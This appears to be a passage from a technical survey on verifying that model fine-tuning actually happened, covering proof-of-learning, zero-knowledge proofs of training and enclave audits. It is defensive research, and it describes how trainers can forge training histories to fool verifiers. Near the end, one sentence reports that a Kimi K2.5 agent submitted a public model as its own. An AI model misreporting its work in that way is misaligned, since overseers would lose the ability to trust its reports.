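Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. A company could prove that it had trained a model that someone else stole, and a company that spreads its training over other people's machines could check the work those machines did. A fine-tuning customer is in much the same position as the second company.

During the run, the trainer stores:

- the weights after every k steps
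- a list of the examples in each batch, with a hash of those examples
- the learning rate and other settings

The trainer encrypts this history so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. After that, the trainer can't alter a checkpoint without the verifier noticing. The verifier then takes four steps:

1. Check the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have started from random values, a statistical test can show whether they fit the stated distribution. If the trainer started from a base model, Jia and colleagues require a proof for that model too. A customer who knows the base model's hash can compare that instead.
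2. Choose a segment and load its first checkpoint, Wₜ.
3. Train for k steps with the listed batches and settings, which gives W′ₜ₊ₖ.
4. Compare the result with the trainer's next checkpoint, Wₜ₊ₖ, and accept the segment if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

Here d is a distance, such as the norm of the difference, and δ is the tolerance. If the optimizer is Adam, the checkpoint must also include Adam's running estimates. Otherwise the repeated segment starts with different estimates and produces different parameters.

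The tolerance has to be larger than the error in an honest repetition and smaller than the reference distance, which is the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. Jia and colleagues measured the error by training ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps and then repeating the training with the same starting weights and batches.

| What they repeated | Error, as a share of the reference distance |
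|---|---|
| Single steps | 0.1% |
| The whole run | 95.5% |
| The whole run, with PyTorch's deterministic settings | 56.9% |

Repeating the whole run produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Repeating short segments keeps the error small because each segment starts from the trainer's own weights.

Shorter segments also require more storage. For a model with 7 billion parameters in bf16, saving the weights every 100 steps of a 6,000-step run takes 840 gigabytes, not counting the optimizer state. If the run trains only a 35-megabyte adapter, saving the adapter at the same interval takes about 2 gigabytes.

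### Choosing which segments to repeat

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier repeats n segments at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of segments that are false | Random checks | Chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 2 | 97% |
| 5% | 60 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

The first row describes the provider that trained for 1,000 steps and invented the other 5,000. Random checks catch that kind of cheating quickly but are poor at finding a single false segment in a long run.

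The formula assumes a run with many more segments than checks. A run of 6,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has only 60 segments. If three of them are false, the verifier has to repeat 38 segments, nearly two thirds of the training, to have a 95% chance of picking at least one false one. With a checkpoint every 10 steps and the same share of false segments, the verifier needs to repeat only 56 of 600 segments, about 9% of the training, for the same chance.

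A forger may need to fake only one segment. Jia and colleagues tested an attack in which a forger claims to have trained a stolen model. The forger briefly trains a new model from random weights, then presents the stolen model as its next checkpoint. Every segment is genuine except the one where the history jumps from the new model to the stolen one.

That jump is easy to find because, in the tests, it was about as long as the reference distance and much longer than any real update. Jia and colleagues therefore have the verifier repeat the largest updates in each pass through the data. Repeating the largest update in each of the 200 passes would find the jump, while repeating 200 updates chosen at random would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

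A forger who knows that the verifier repeats the largest updates can exploit this, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) forged a history to fool a verifier who repeats the five largest updates in each pass. They made five genuine updates per pass with a very high learning rate, so that these would be the largest, and filled in the rest with false ones that took little computation. The verifier always picked the genuine updates. A few random checks would probably have exposed the forgery, because most of the updates were false. A verifier is therefore safer repeating some of the largest updates and some random ones, and choosing the random ones after the trainer has committed to the history.

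A small number of checks can reveal much of the training data. By Jia and colleagues' formula, a verifier who repeats one step in each of 200 passes will see about 40% of the examples at least once, because the repeated batch contains different examples in each pass. In a fine-tuning run with three passes and equally small batches, the verifier would see under 1%.

### Forged histories made of tiny steps

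A forger can spread the distance over many small steps instead of making one large jump. Zhang, Liu and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The forger invents a series of checkpoints leading to the stolen model, each closer to the next than the tolerance, and alters the training images very slightly so that training on them hardly moves the weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights stay near the starting checkpoint and so end up close enough to the next one to pass.

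The altered images looked the same as the originals. For ResNet-20, the attack took less time than honest training when the forged history had at most about 4,000 steps.

Fang and colleagues replied that the attack worked only because the forger could choose how often to save checkpoints. In one experiment, the segments were 100 steps long and the tolerance was 10%. When Fang and colleagues made both about ten times smaller, the attack failed. They then found a simpler attack without this weakness, in which the forger leaves the images alone and claims to have used a learning rate so low that no batch could move the weights far. This attack takes almost no computing, and it passed with a tolerance of 0.8% even when the verifier repeated every segment.

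A fine-tuning customer has some protection that the verifier in these experiments lacked. Zhang and colleagues point out that a verifier who already has the dataset can detect altered examples. A customer who agreed on a learning rate in advance would also notice if the training history showed a much lower one. But neither precaution helps if the tolerance is larger than a normal update. The verifier could repeat a segment with the right data and learning rate, get a normal update, and still accept a checkpoint whose parameters had barely changed.

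One possible remedy is to tighten the tolerance as training proceeds, since Zhang and colleagues found that honest repetitions had larger errors early in training than later. They also note that a forger could respond by placing the later checkpoints closer together.

Fang and colleagues suggest tying the tolerance to the size of the update. Let g be the update in the trainer's history and g′ the one that the verifier gets. The verifier accepts the segment if

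‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

With α = 1 and two updates of equal length, the rule requires the angle between them to be less than 60 degrees. A forger can no longer pass by making the updates tiny, because the tolerance shrinks with them. The rule stopped every attack known at the time.

Nobody has proved that this check will stop the next attack. Fang and colleagues could not show which tolerance is best, because that depends on how hardware noise behaves during training, which researchers don't yet understand well enough. They also could not rule out that someone who knows the final weights could find a genuine training path to them that takes little computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a version of proof-of-learning that withstands such attacks as an open problem.

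### When the tolerance is larger than the training

A loose tolerance can also hide an honest mistake. Suppose a fault on the trainer's machine keeps an adapter from changing, but the same code works on the verifier's machine. When the verifier repeats the segment, the adapter moves a distance of 0.10. The trainer's checkpoints before and after the segment are identical, so the two results are 0.10 apart. The verifier would reject the segment with a tolerance of 0.01, but would accept it with a tolerance of 0.15, even though the trainer trained nothing.

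This is a particular risk in fine-tuning, where even a successful run moves the weights only a little. The reference distance comes from models trained from scratch and is very large. In Fang and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, two independently trained models were 58 apart, while the norm of the weights was only about 45. A tolerance of 10% of that distance is 5.8, or 13% of the norm. The instruction-tuned language models that Altaf measured had moved by 1% to 13% over their entire training. A verifier who allowed the same relative error for those models could accept the base model as the finished model.

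The verifier should therefore measure the error against the movement in the segment. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, do this by dividing the distance between the two results by the average distance that they moved:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the trainer's checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵᵢ is the verifier's result.

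| What happened in the segment | Error |
|---|---|
| The two results are identical and differ from the start | 0 |
| Both moved equally far, in unrelated directions | About 1.41 |
| Only one of the two moved | 2, the highest possible value |
| Neither moved | 0 divided by 0 |

The last row shows an inert run that the verifier has reproduced. The formula has no value in this case, and a program that treats the missing value as zero would report a perfect match. The verifier should make the program stop and report that the weights did not change.

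### Checking which data the trainer used

Proof-of-learning is designed to stop forgers who want to do less work than an honest trainer, but a trainer who wants to hide harmful data might be willing to do more. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, Proof-of-Training-Data. No trainer, even one with a lot of computing power, should be able to train a model on one dataset and convince the verifier that it came from another.

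As in proof-of-learning, the trainer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints. The trainer must also commit to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. This stops a forger from picking starting weights close to the desired result, or from arranging the batches to push the weights towards it. In fine-tuning, the base model already fixes the starting weights, so the seed only needs to fix the order of the data.

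Choi and colleagues also found a cheap way to test every segment without repeating it. A model does slightly better on examples it has just seen. They measure this for an example x as

memorization = average loss on unseen examples − loss on x

In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open language models, memorization of a training segment's examples was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment and then faded. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. To test a segment, the verifier checks whether memorization of a small sample of its examples jumps between the checkpoints before and after the segment.

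The same measurement can reveal skipped data. The verifier calculates the jump for a set of unseen examples and notes the value that separates the lowest tenth from the rest. By definition, 10% of unseen examples fall below that value. Suppose that only 2% of the examples the model trained on do. If a trainer secretly skips half of a segment, the share of its examples below the value is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

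The verifier divides 6% by 10% and concludes that the trainer skipped at most 60% of the segment. For an honest trainer, the calculation would be 2% divided by 10%, which gives an upper limit of 20%. Because that limit is above zero, even an honest trainer could not prove in this example that it had skipped nothing.

Choi and colleagues report that their methods can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run and catch all the known attacks on proof-of-learning. They don't claim the methods are provably secure, and a trainer who changes only a few examples will almost certainly escape detection. The memorization test also depends on the model briefly overfitting to its data, which may not happen in every run.

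The test can catch faults in the training code that repetition would miss. If the weights did not change between two checkpoints, every example has the same loss at both, so the jump is exactly zero. A verifier would see that the model had learned nothing from the segment, even if repeating it gave a perfect match. But the test can't show which parameters changed. An image classifier with a frozen head could still show some memorization through its normalization layers.

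### Getting identical results on different GPUs

If a repeated run gave exactly the same weights, the verifier would not need a tolerance, which a forger could exploit. The main obstacle is rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds away each small number in turn and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Different types of GPU divide up large calculations differently, so they add the same numbers in a different order.

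Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, repeatedly got identical weights on one type of GPU using PyTorch's deterministic settings, but the weights differed when they switched to another type. To remove this difference, they did the calculations in 64-bit numbers and rounded each layer's output to 32 bits. The results from different GPUs usually differ only in the last few digits, which the rounding removes.

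Rounding fails when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two values that the format can store. For example, suppose both machines round to two decimal places. The trainer's GPU gets 0.12499 and rounds it to 0.12, while the auditor's gets 0.12501 and rounds it to 0.13. The difference grows over later steps. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer record that it rounded down, so that the auditor can round down too.

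The trainer records a rounding direction only when its result is far enough from the nearest value that the format can store. Otherwise, copying the direction could give the auditor the wrong value. For example, if the trainer gets 0.11999 and the auditor gets 0.12001, both should round to 0.12. The trainer rounds up to reach 0.12, but the auditor would get 0.13 by rounding up too.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got exactly the same weights on every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. They tested it on two models:

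| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Training | From scratch, 100 passes over 50,000 images | Fine-tuning, one pass over 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare |
| Rounding record per step | 91 to 96 MB | 18 to 20 MB |
| Rounding decisions the auditor had to correct per step | About 25 | About 21 |

The method increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor. Storage is the bigger problem. At 91 megabytes per step, the record for the whole ResNet-50 run would take about 7 terabytes. The much shorter GPT-2 run would need about 39 gigabytes. The auditor used at most 0.000009% of the recorded decisions, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones the auditor will need. Rounding more coarsely may help, since the auditor had nothing to correct in either test when Srivastava and colleagues rounded to 27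 bits instead of 32.

#### Finding the step where two runs part

Exact results also make disputes easier to settle. Srivastava and colleagues call their scheme optimistic because nobody checks the training unless the client becomes suspicious and asks an auditor to repeat the whole run. The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints and combine the hashes into a tree, with one hash at the top that depends on all the others. If the top hashes match, all the checkpoints match.

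If the root hashes don't match, the trainer and the auditor work down the tree, at each level following the first branch where their hashes differ. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge then has to repeat only the training segment leading to that checkpoint to find out who is wrong. This also protects the trainer from a false accusation by the auditor.

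A dishonest trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use could try to influence the result through the rounding record. The trainer could work out where the two machines would round differently, try both directions in those places and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the trainer little power, because there are few such places and every version still comes from the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to later work.

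The experiments also don't show how well the method works at larger scales. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 60 times the size of this GPT-2, and trainers often split such models over several GPUs, which the method does not yet cover. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so a provider of a closed model has to find an auditor it trusts with them or have protected hardware repeat the segments.

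### Repeating the mistake

A faithful repetition also reproduces any fault in the training code. For example, if the optimizer's parameter list omits the adapter, the adapter stays unchanged in both the original run and the repetition. The distance between the two results is then zero, so every segment passes at any tolerance and checking more segments doesn't help.

The faults described earlier would not all behave in the same way.

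| Fault | Would a repetition match? | What would reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier's new head frozen | Yes | The head is identical in the first and last checkpoints |
| VectraYX's attention matrices not loaded | Yes, if the history starts after the loading | The first checkpoint differs from the original language model |
| Updates lost to bf16 rounding | Yes | Most of the larger weights never change |
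| Opacus adapter not updated | Yes on the same setup, no on a CPU | The adapter keeps its starting values |
| SOFT's base weights not saved | Yes from the beginning, probably not from a later checkpoint | The checkpoints contain only an adapter |

Repeating a segment would probably reveal SOFT's fault, because the verifier would load the saved adapter without the trained base weights that belong with it. The gradients would then differ from those in the original run, and the adapter would end up with different weights.

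The history that the trainer stores for proof-of-learning makes most of these faults easier to find. For example, it includes the starting weights of the image classifier's new head. Before repeating any training, the verifier can compare the first checkpoint with the base model, and the last checkpoint with both the first checkpoint and the delivered file. If a parameter that the trainer promised to train is the same in all of them, the claim that it changed is false, however well the repeated segments match.

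Copying the trainer's setup exactly can also hide faults, as it would have in the Opacus case. A verifier looking for honest mistakes should therefore repeat at least one segment on different hardware or with a separately written program, and investigate any difference in the results larger than rounding can explain.

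## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

Repeating a segment of training requires the weights and the data, and either may be confidential. A verifier can instead ask for a mathematical proof that the training followed the agreed rules, or have a sealed-off part of a processor do the checking. Both methods can give strong evidence that a stated program produced the final weights, but neither normally checks whether the weights changed.

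### How a proof of training works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret numbers behind it. For a training run, the procedure has four steps:

1. The trainer commits to the starting weights, the dataset and the program, including settings such as the learning rate.
2. The trainer runs the program and commits to the weights after each step.
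3. The trainer expresses every calculation in the run as equations between whole numbers, called constraints.
4. The trainer proves that it knows numbers that match all the commitments and satisfy all the constraints.

The verifier can check the proof much faster than the trainer can produce it, because two different polynomials agree at very few points. For example, the lines 3x + 2 and 5x − 4 meet only at x = 3. If a trainer falsely claims they are the same line, a verifier who tests the claim at a random x will almost certainly expose it. Proof systems turn matrix multiplications into claims about polynomials and test them at points chosen from about 2²⁵⁴ possible values. Some functions, such as the softmax that turns a model's scores into probabilities, are not polynomials, so the trainer instead shows that every input-output pair it used for them appears in a public table.

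### The statement for one LoRA step

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, prove LoRA training in this way. Take one frozen matrix W with an adapter, and write s for the scaling factor α/r. With the simplest optimizer, the trainer proves that it knows a batch from the committed dataset, and weights that match the commitments, such that

- W′ = W + sBₜAₜ
- G is the gradient of the loss on that batch with respect to W′
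- Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ − ηs GAₜᵀ
- Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ − ηs BₜᵀG

The proof supports the isolation claim by using the same commitment to the frozen weights W at every step, which is why W has no step number. Only the adapter gets new commitments, so a trainer who changed W partway through could not complete the proof. The verifier still has to check that the commitment to W belongs to the agreed base model and covers every frozen tensor, including embeddings and normalization scales. If the trainer merges the adapter into W and rounds the result before delivery, the proof has to cover the merging and rounding too.

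The proof guarantees only that the constraints hold, so their details matter. In their paper, Liao and colleagues give the gradient of A as GBᵀ, but the matrix dimensions fit only BᵀG. Their code is public, so a verifier can check which formula it enforces.

The tests covered six language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on one GPU, using a batch of one example and adapters on one type of attention matrix. Producing the proof took 122 to 249 seconds, and computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

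Three passes over 100,000 examples require 300,000 such calculations. If proving time grows in proportion, the proofs alone would take about 14 months on one GPU, even for the smallest model.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

In October 2025, Akgül and colleagues reported much lower overhead for a system that also covers the choice of data. Before training, the trainer publishes three values: a hash of the base model, a commitment to the dataset, and a hash of a manifest that lists the settings, the adapter's location and rank, and which tensors are frozen. The dataset commitment is a tree of hashes with one leaf per example. Each leaf also covers the example's source, licence and preprocessing. The commitment prevents the trainer from changing a licence label later, but it does not show that the label was correct.

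The system chooses batches in one of two ways. In public mode, the trainer publishes a random seed, and the verifier uses it to work out which examples belong in each batch. In private mode, the seed stays secret, and the trainer proves that each example belongs to the committed dataset without revealing which one it is. If the trainer picks the seed alone, it can try many seeds and keep the one whose batches it prefers, so the verifier should help choose the seed.

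The proof can also enforce limits on how many examples of each kind the trainer uses, such as a maximum number of medical questions per pass. To ensure that only the adapter changes, the constraints require every frozen tensor to match its published hash, and they apply the AdamW update to the adapter matrices A and B.

| | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one step, with texts of 2,048 tokens | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
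| Time to check the final proof | 0.18 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| Increase in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on English data | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The proof for one step is 220 kilobytes. The system combines the step proofs into one final proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes, depending on the proof method.

#### What the approximations allow

The system stores numbers in fixed point, by default in multiples of 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006. If it stores the adapter's weights at this precision, rounding will remove any update smaller than 0.00003, much as bf16 rounding can. The experiments lowered the learning rate gradually during training, so updates near the end of a run would be most likely to disappear.

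The tolerance is a bigger concern. Akgül and colleagues accept a result if each number is within a set tolerance of the exact value, by default at least 0.003. An ordinary Adam step at a learning rate of 0.0001 is about 30 times smaller than that. If the constraints apply this tolerance to every updated weight, as the paper's description implies, an adapter whose weights never changed could pass at every step.

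In their tests, the proof failed when they altered the learning rate or an AdamW setting. But the constraints compare these settings directly with the manifest, so the tests don't show whether the proof would also fail if an update were missing.

#### How far to trust the figures

The paper promises software containers and verification scripts but doesn't link to them, and it reports no independent reproduction. Its timings are hard to judge because it doesn't name the base model or give its size. The standard batch has 64 examples, so 16.8 seconds per step is about 0.26 seconds per example. Liao and colleagues needed at least 122 seconds per example, more than 400 times as long. A small base model, shorter calculations or more GPUs could explain some of the gap.

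The step counts are also hard to reconcile. One pass over the 200,000 English examples in batches of 64 takes just over 3,000 steps, but the reported proofs for one pass cover 10,000 steps. Until someone can run the code, the paper is best read as a design with unconfirmed performance figures.

### Smaller models in peer-reviewed work

Proofs of training published at peer-reviewed conferences cover much smaller models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare four of them in *zkLLMPoT*. They reran the first system on their own hardware and took the figures for the other three from the original papers.

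| System and year | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT, 2023 | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for commitments | 30 seconds |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per step, plus 4 for commitments | 0.13 seconds |
| ZKAudit, 2024 | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step | 0.006 seconds |
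| Confidential-DPproof, 2024 | Logistic regression with differential privacy | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours, because the verifier takes part throughout |

At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 6,000 steps would take about two months, not counting the commitments. That estimate is for a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as a small language model.

Once the trainer has committed to the values at the start and end of each step, it can prove different steps in parallel. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also combines the proofs for many layers and steps, whatever order they ran in.

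### What trusted hardware signs

Trusted hardware takes less computation than a cryptographic proof because it runs the ordinary calculation without generating a proof. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that keeps its code and data separate from the rest of the machine. Even someone who controls the operating system should not be able to change what happens inside it.

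An outsider checks an enclave through remote attestation. The processor hashes the program in the enclave, puts the hash in a report, and signs the report with a key certified by the manufacturer. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected program. The program can also include its own results in the report, such as a hash of the final weights or a statement that a test passed.

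The outsider then has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip properly and kept its keys safe, and that the provider, which has the machine in its building, cannot break into the chip. Someone must also have read the program, because a hash identifies a program without showing that it is correct. If a fault in the program leaves the adapter unchanged, the processor will still sign the report.

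Running all of training inside an enclave is often impractical. Jin and colleagues tried it with ViT-Large, a fairly small image model, and training took 211 seconds instead of 7. Their enclave had only 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for the language models they tested. Some newer GPUs have their own enclaves, but support varies between types of accelerator.

### AFTUNE

AFTUNE, the system that Jin and colleagues propose, trains at nearly full speed on ordinary GPUs and later rechecks parts of the run in an enclave. Its threat model allows for a dishonest provider that controls everything outside the enclave but excludes attacks on the enclave.

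AFTUNE divides a run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few steps. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and one pass over 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps. With four layers and eight steps per block, the run has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks. An audit proceeds as follows:

1. During training, the provider saves the activations and gradients that pass between blocks, along with weights and optimizer states at regular intervals.
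2. The provider sends the customer hashes of these values and of the weights at the start and end of each block.
3. After training, the customer chooses which blocks to check.
4. The enclave loads a chosen block and checks the saved values against the hashes.
5. It repeats the forward pass, the backward pass and the updates, then compares the results with the saved ones, allowing for rounding.
6. It tells the customer whether the block passed, without revealing the weights.

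Each block takes its inputs from its neighbours, so the hashes form a chain that starts from the published hash of the base model and the customer's own data. The customer should wait until training ends before checking, because early checks could help the provider guess which blocks are safe to falsify.

#### Cost and detection

| Model and training method | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
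|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, all weights | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 21% | 146 GB | 48 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 16% | 115 GB | 34 seconds |
| DINOv2-Giant (images), all weights | 44% | 19 GB | 26 seconds |
| ViT-Large (images), all weights | 31% | 3 GB | 15 seconds |

These figures are for plain gradient descent. With AdamW, which is more common for language models, training all of Llama's weights took 33% longer than without AFTUNE and needed 207 gigabytes. Storage is the main obstacle, since three passes over 100,000 examples would need about 21 terabytes for Llama, even with plain gradient descent.

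Jin and colleagues also calculated the chance of catching various kinds of cheating in the Llama run.

| What the provider does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20% | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples, and the customer checks only blocks that receive input data | 10% | 97.8% |
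| Alters 10% of the parameters at one moment | 50% | 50% |

A 5% check covers seven blocks and takes less than six minutes of enclave time, not counting preparation. The 97.8% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the 10% is apparently a share of all 128 blocks, and only 16 of those receive input data. The customer would be checking about 13 of those 16. In the last row, the change is confined to one block, so the chance of catching it equals the share of blocks checked.

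AFTUNE can also check whether the provider is serving the model it trained. The provider records some of the activations behind each answer, and the enclave can recompute them from the committed weights. This added 4% to 15% to response times for the two language models. In bf16, rounding errors were large enough to hide a deliberate change to an answer, so AFTUNE recommends at least 32-bit numbers for this check.

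#### Would AFTUNE notice an inert run?

The existence of the commitments shows only that the provider hashed some values. Jin and colleagues write that it already proves that training occurred, but an inert run also has activations, gradients and weights to hash.

Checking a block may not expose the fault either. The enclave measures the error relative to the size of the weights, so unchanged weights can pass if the tolerance is larger than a normal update. Choi and colleagues' error measure would avoid this problem.

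The experiments may have had a similar problem. They used bf16 and plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.00001, to train the language models. If the gradient for all 8 billion parameters has a norm of about 1, one step moves the model a total distance of only 0.00001. Unless the program kept 32-bit master weights, rounding would have erased nearly every update. The errors in the recomputed weights may therefore have been small partly because the weights barely moved.

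The customer can use the hashes to detect an inert run without access to the weights. The provider commits to a hash of each layer's parameters at the start and end of every block. If a layer's first and last hashes match, the layer did not change. With a separate hash for every tensor, the customer could check the change and isolation claims for the whole model in the same way. The enclave would only have to confirm that the first and last hashes belong to the real weights.

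### Valid proofs of runs that trained nothing

Whether a proof or an attestation exposes a fault depends on which program it covers. A zero-knowledge proof usually enforces the equations of the agreed training method, while an attested run executes the trainer's own code, including any bugs.

| Fault | Proof based on the LoRA equations | Attested run of the trainer's code |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer's list omits the adapter | Fails if the tolerance is small enough | Valid |
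| The agreed settings freeze the adapter or set its learning rate to zero | Valid | Valid |
| A and B both start at zero | Valid | Valid |
| The program loads the wrong starting weights | Fails, because they don't match the commitment | Valid, unless the code hashes the weights after loading |
| The trainer delivers the wrong file | Valid, but the file doesn't match the final commitment | Valid, but the file doesn't match the signed hash |

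The second row is the simplest example of a valid proof for an inert run. If the learning rate is zero, the LoRA equations become Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ and Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ, which the unchanged adapter satisfies exactly. In the third row, A and B both start at zero. Each matrix's gradient has the other matrix as a factor, so both gradients are zero and the adapter never starts to learn. The trainer followed the stated program on the committed data in both cases.

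### Adding a change condition

To rule out such runs, the parties can agree before training on a list of tensors that must change, and add a constraint for each. Proof systems work with equations, so the constraint has to express "not equal" as an equation. One way to do this relies on every number except zero having an inverse in the arithmetic of these systems.

After the trainer has committed to the final weights, the verifier picks random numbers ρᵢ, one for each entry of the tensor. The trainer calculates

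d = Σᵢ ρᵢ (final weightᵢ − starting weightᵢ)

and proves that it knows a number z for which dz = 1. If the tensor didn't change, d is zero and no such z exists. If it did change, d is almost certainly not zero.

Suppose a tensor has three entries and only the second changed, by 3. With random numbers 2, 5 and 7, d is 15. In arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 17, z is 8, because 15 × 8 = 120 leaves a remainder of 1. The trainer can keep d and z secret.

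A trainer can satisfy this condition by changing one entry by the smallest possible amount. A stricter version sets a minimum distance m. For an adapter, it should apply to the product BA, because weight decay can change A while B stays at zero. If the product starts at zero, the condition is

s² × trace((BᵀB)(AAᵀ)) ≥ m²

The left side is the squared norm of the adapter's contribution. BᵀB and AAᵀ are only r × r matrices, and the trainer needs to prove the condition only once, at the end of the run, so the proof should take little computation compared with proving the training steps.

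Choosing m is harder. With a minimum of 0.1% of the base matrix's norm, the VectraYX adapter would have passed on average, although Santillana considered it barely trained. A much higher minimum could reject a successful run that needed only a small change.

An enclave can apply the same test without any special arithmetic. It would load each tensor from the first and last checkpoints, subtract one from the other, and sign a list of which tensors changed and by how much. Jin and colleagues already assume that any one tensor fits in the enclave's memory. A customer of a closed service would then get the results of a full weight comparison without seeing the weights.

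### Change without useful learning

A run can meet all these conditions without teaching the model anything useful. For example, Altaf's control run used scrambled preferences, but a proof that the trainer used that dataset and that the right tensors changed would still be valid.

To get evidence of learning, the verifier can add a test of the final model. Liang and colleagues' method proves a model's score without proving how anyone trained it. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the loss. The trainer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test examples, so the trainer can't tailor the model to them. The trainer proves the score that the committed weights achieve on those examples without showing the auditor the weights. The auditor can also ask for a proof that the final model scores better than the base model.

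The time a proof takes doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For one text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates leave out the time for commitments. They are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, run on made-up numbers instead of a trained model, so a complete proof may take longer.

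A proof of the score does not show where the model came from. A trainer could commit to a better model that someone else trained, as the Kimi K2.5 agent did when it submitted a public model as its own. The verifier therefore needs the training proof and the score proof to refer to the same commitment to the final weights.

The result also depends on the test examples. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which extra training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, but raised its loss on the kind of text it was originally trained on from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested the model only on biomedical text would have seen a clear improvement and missed the damage.
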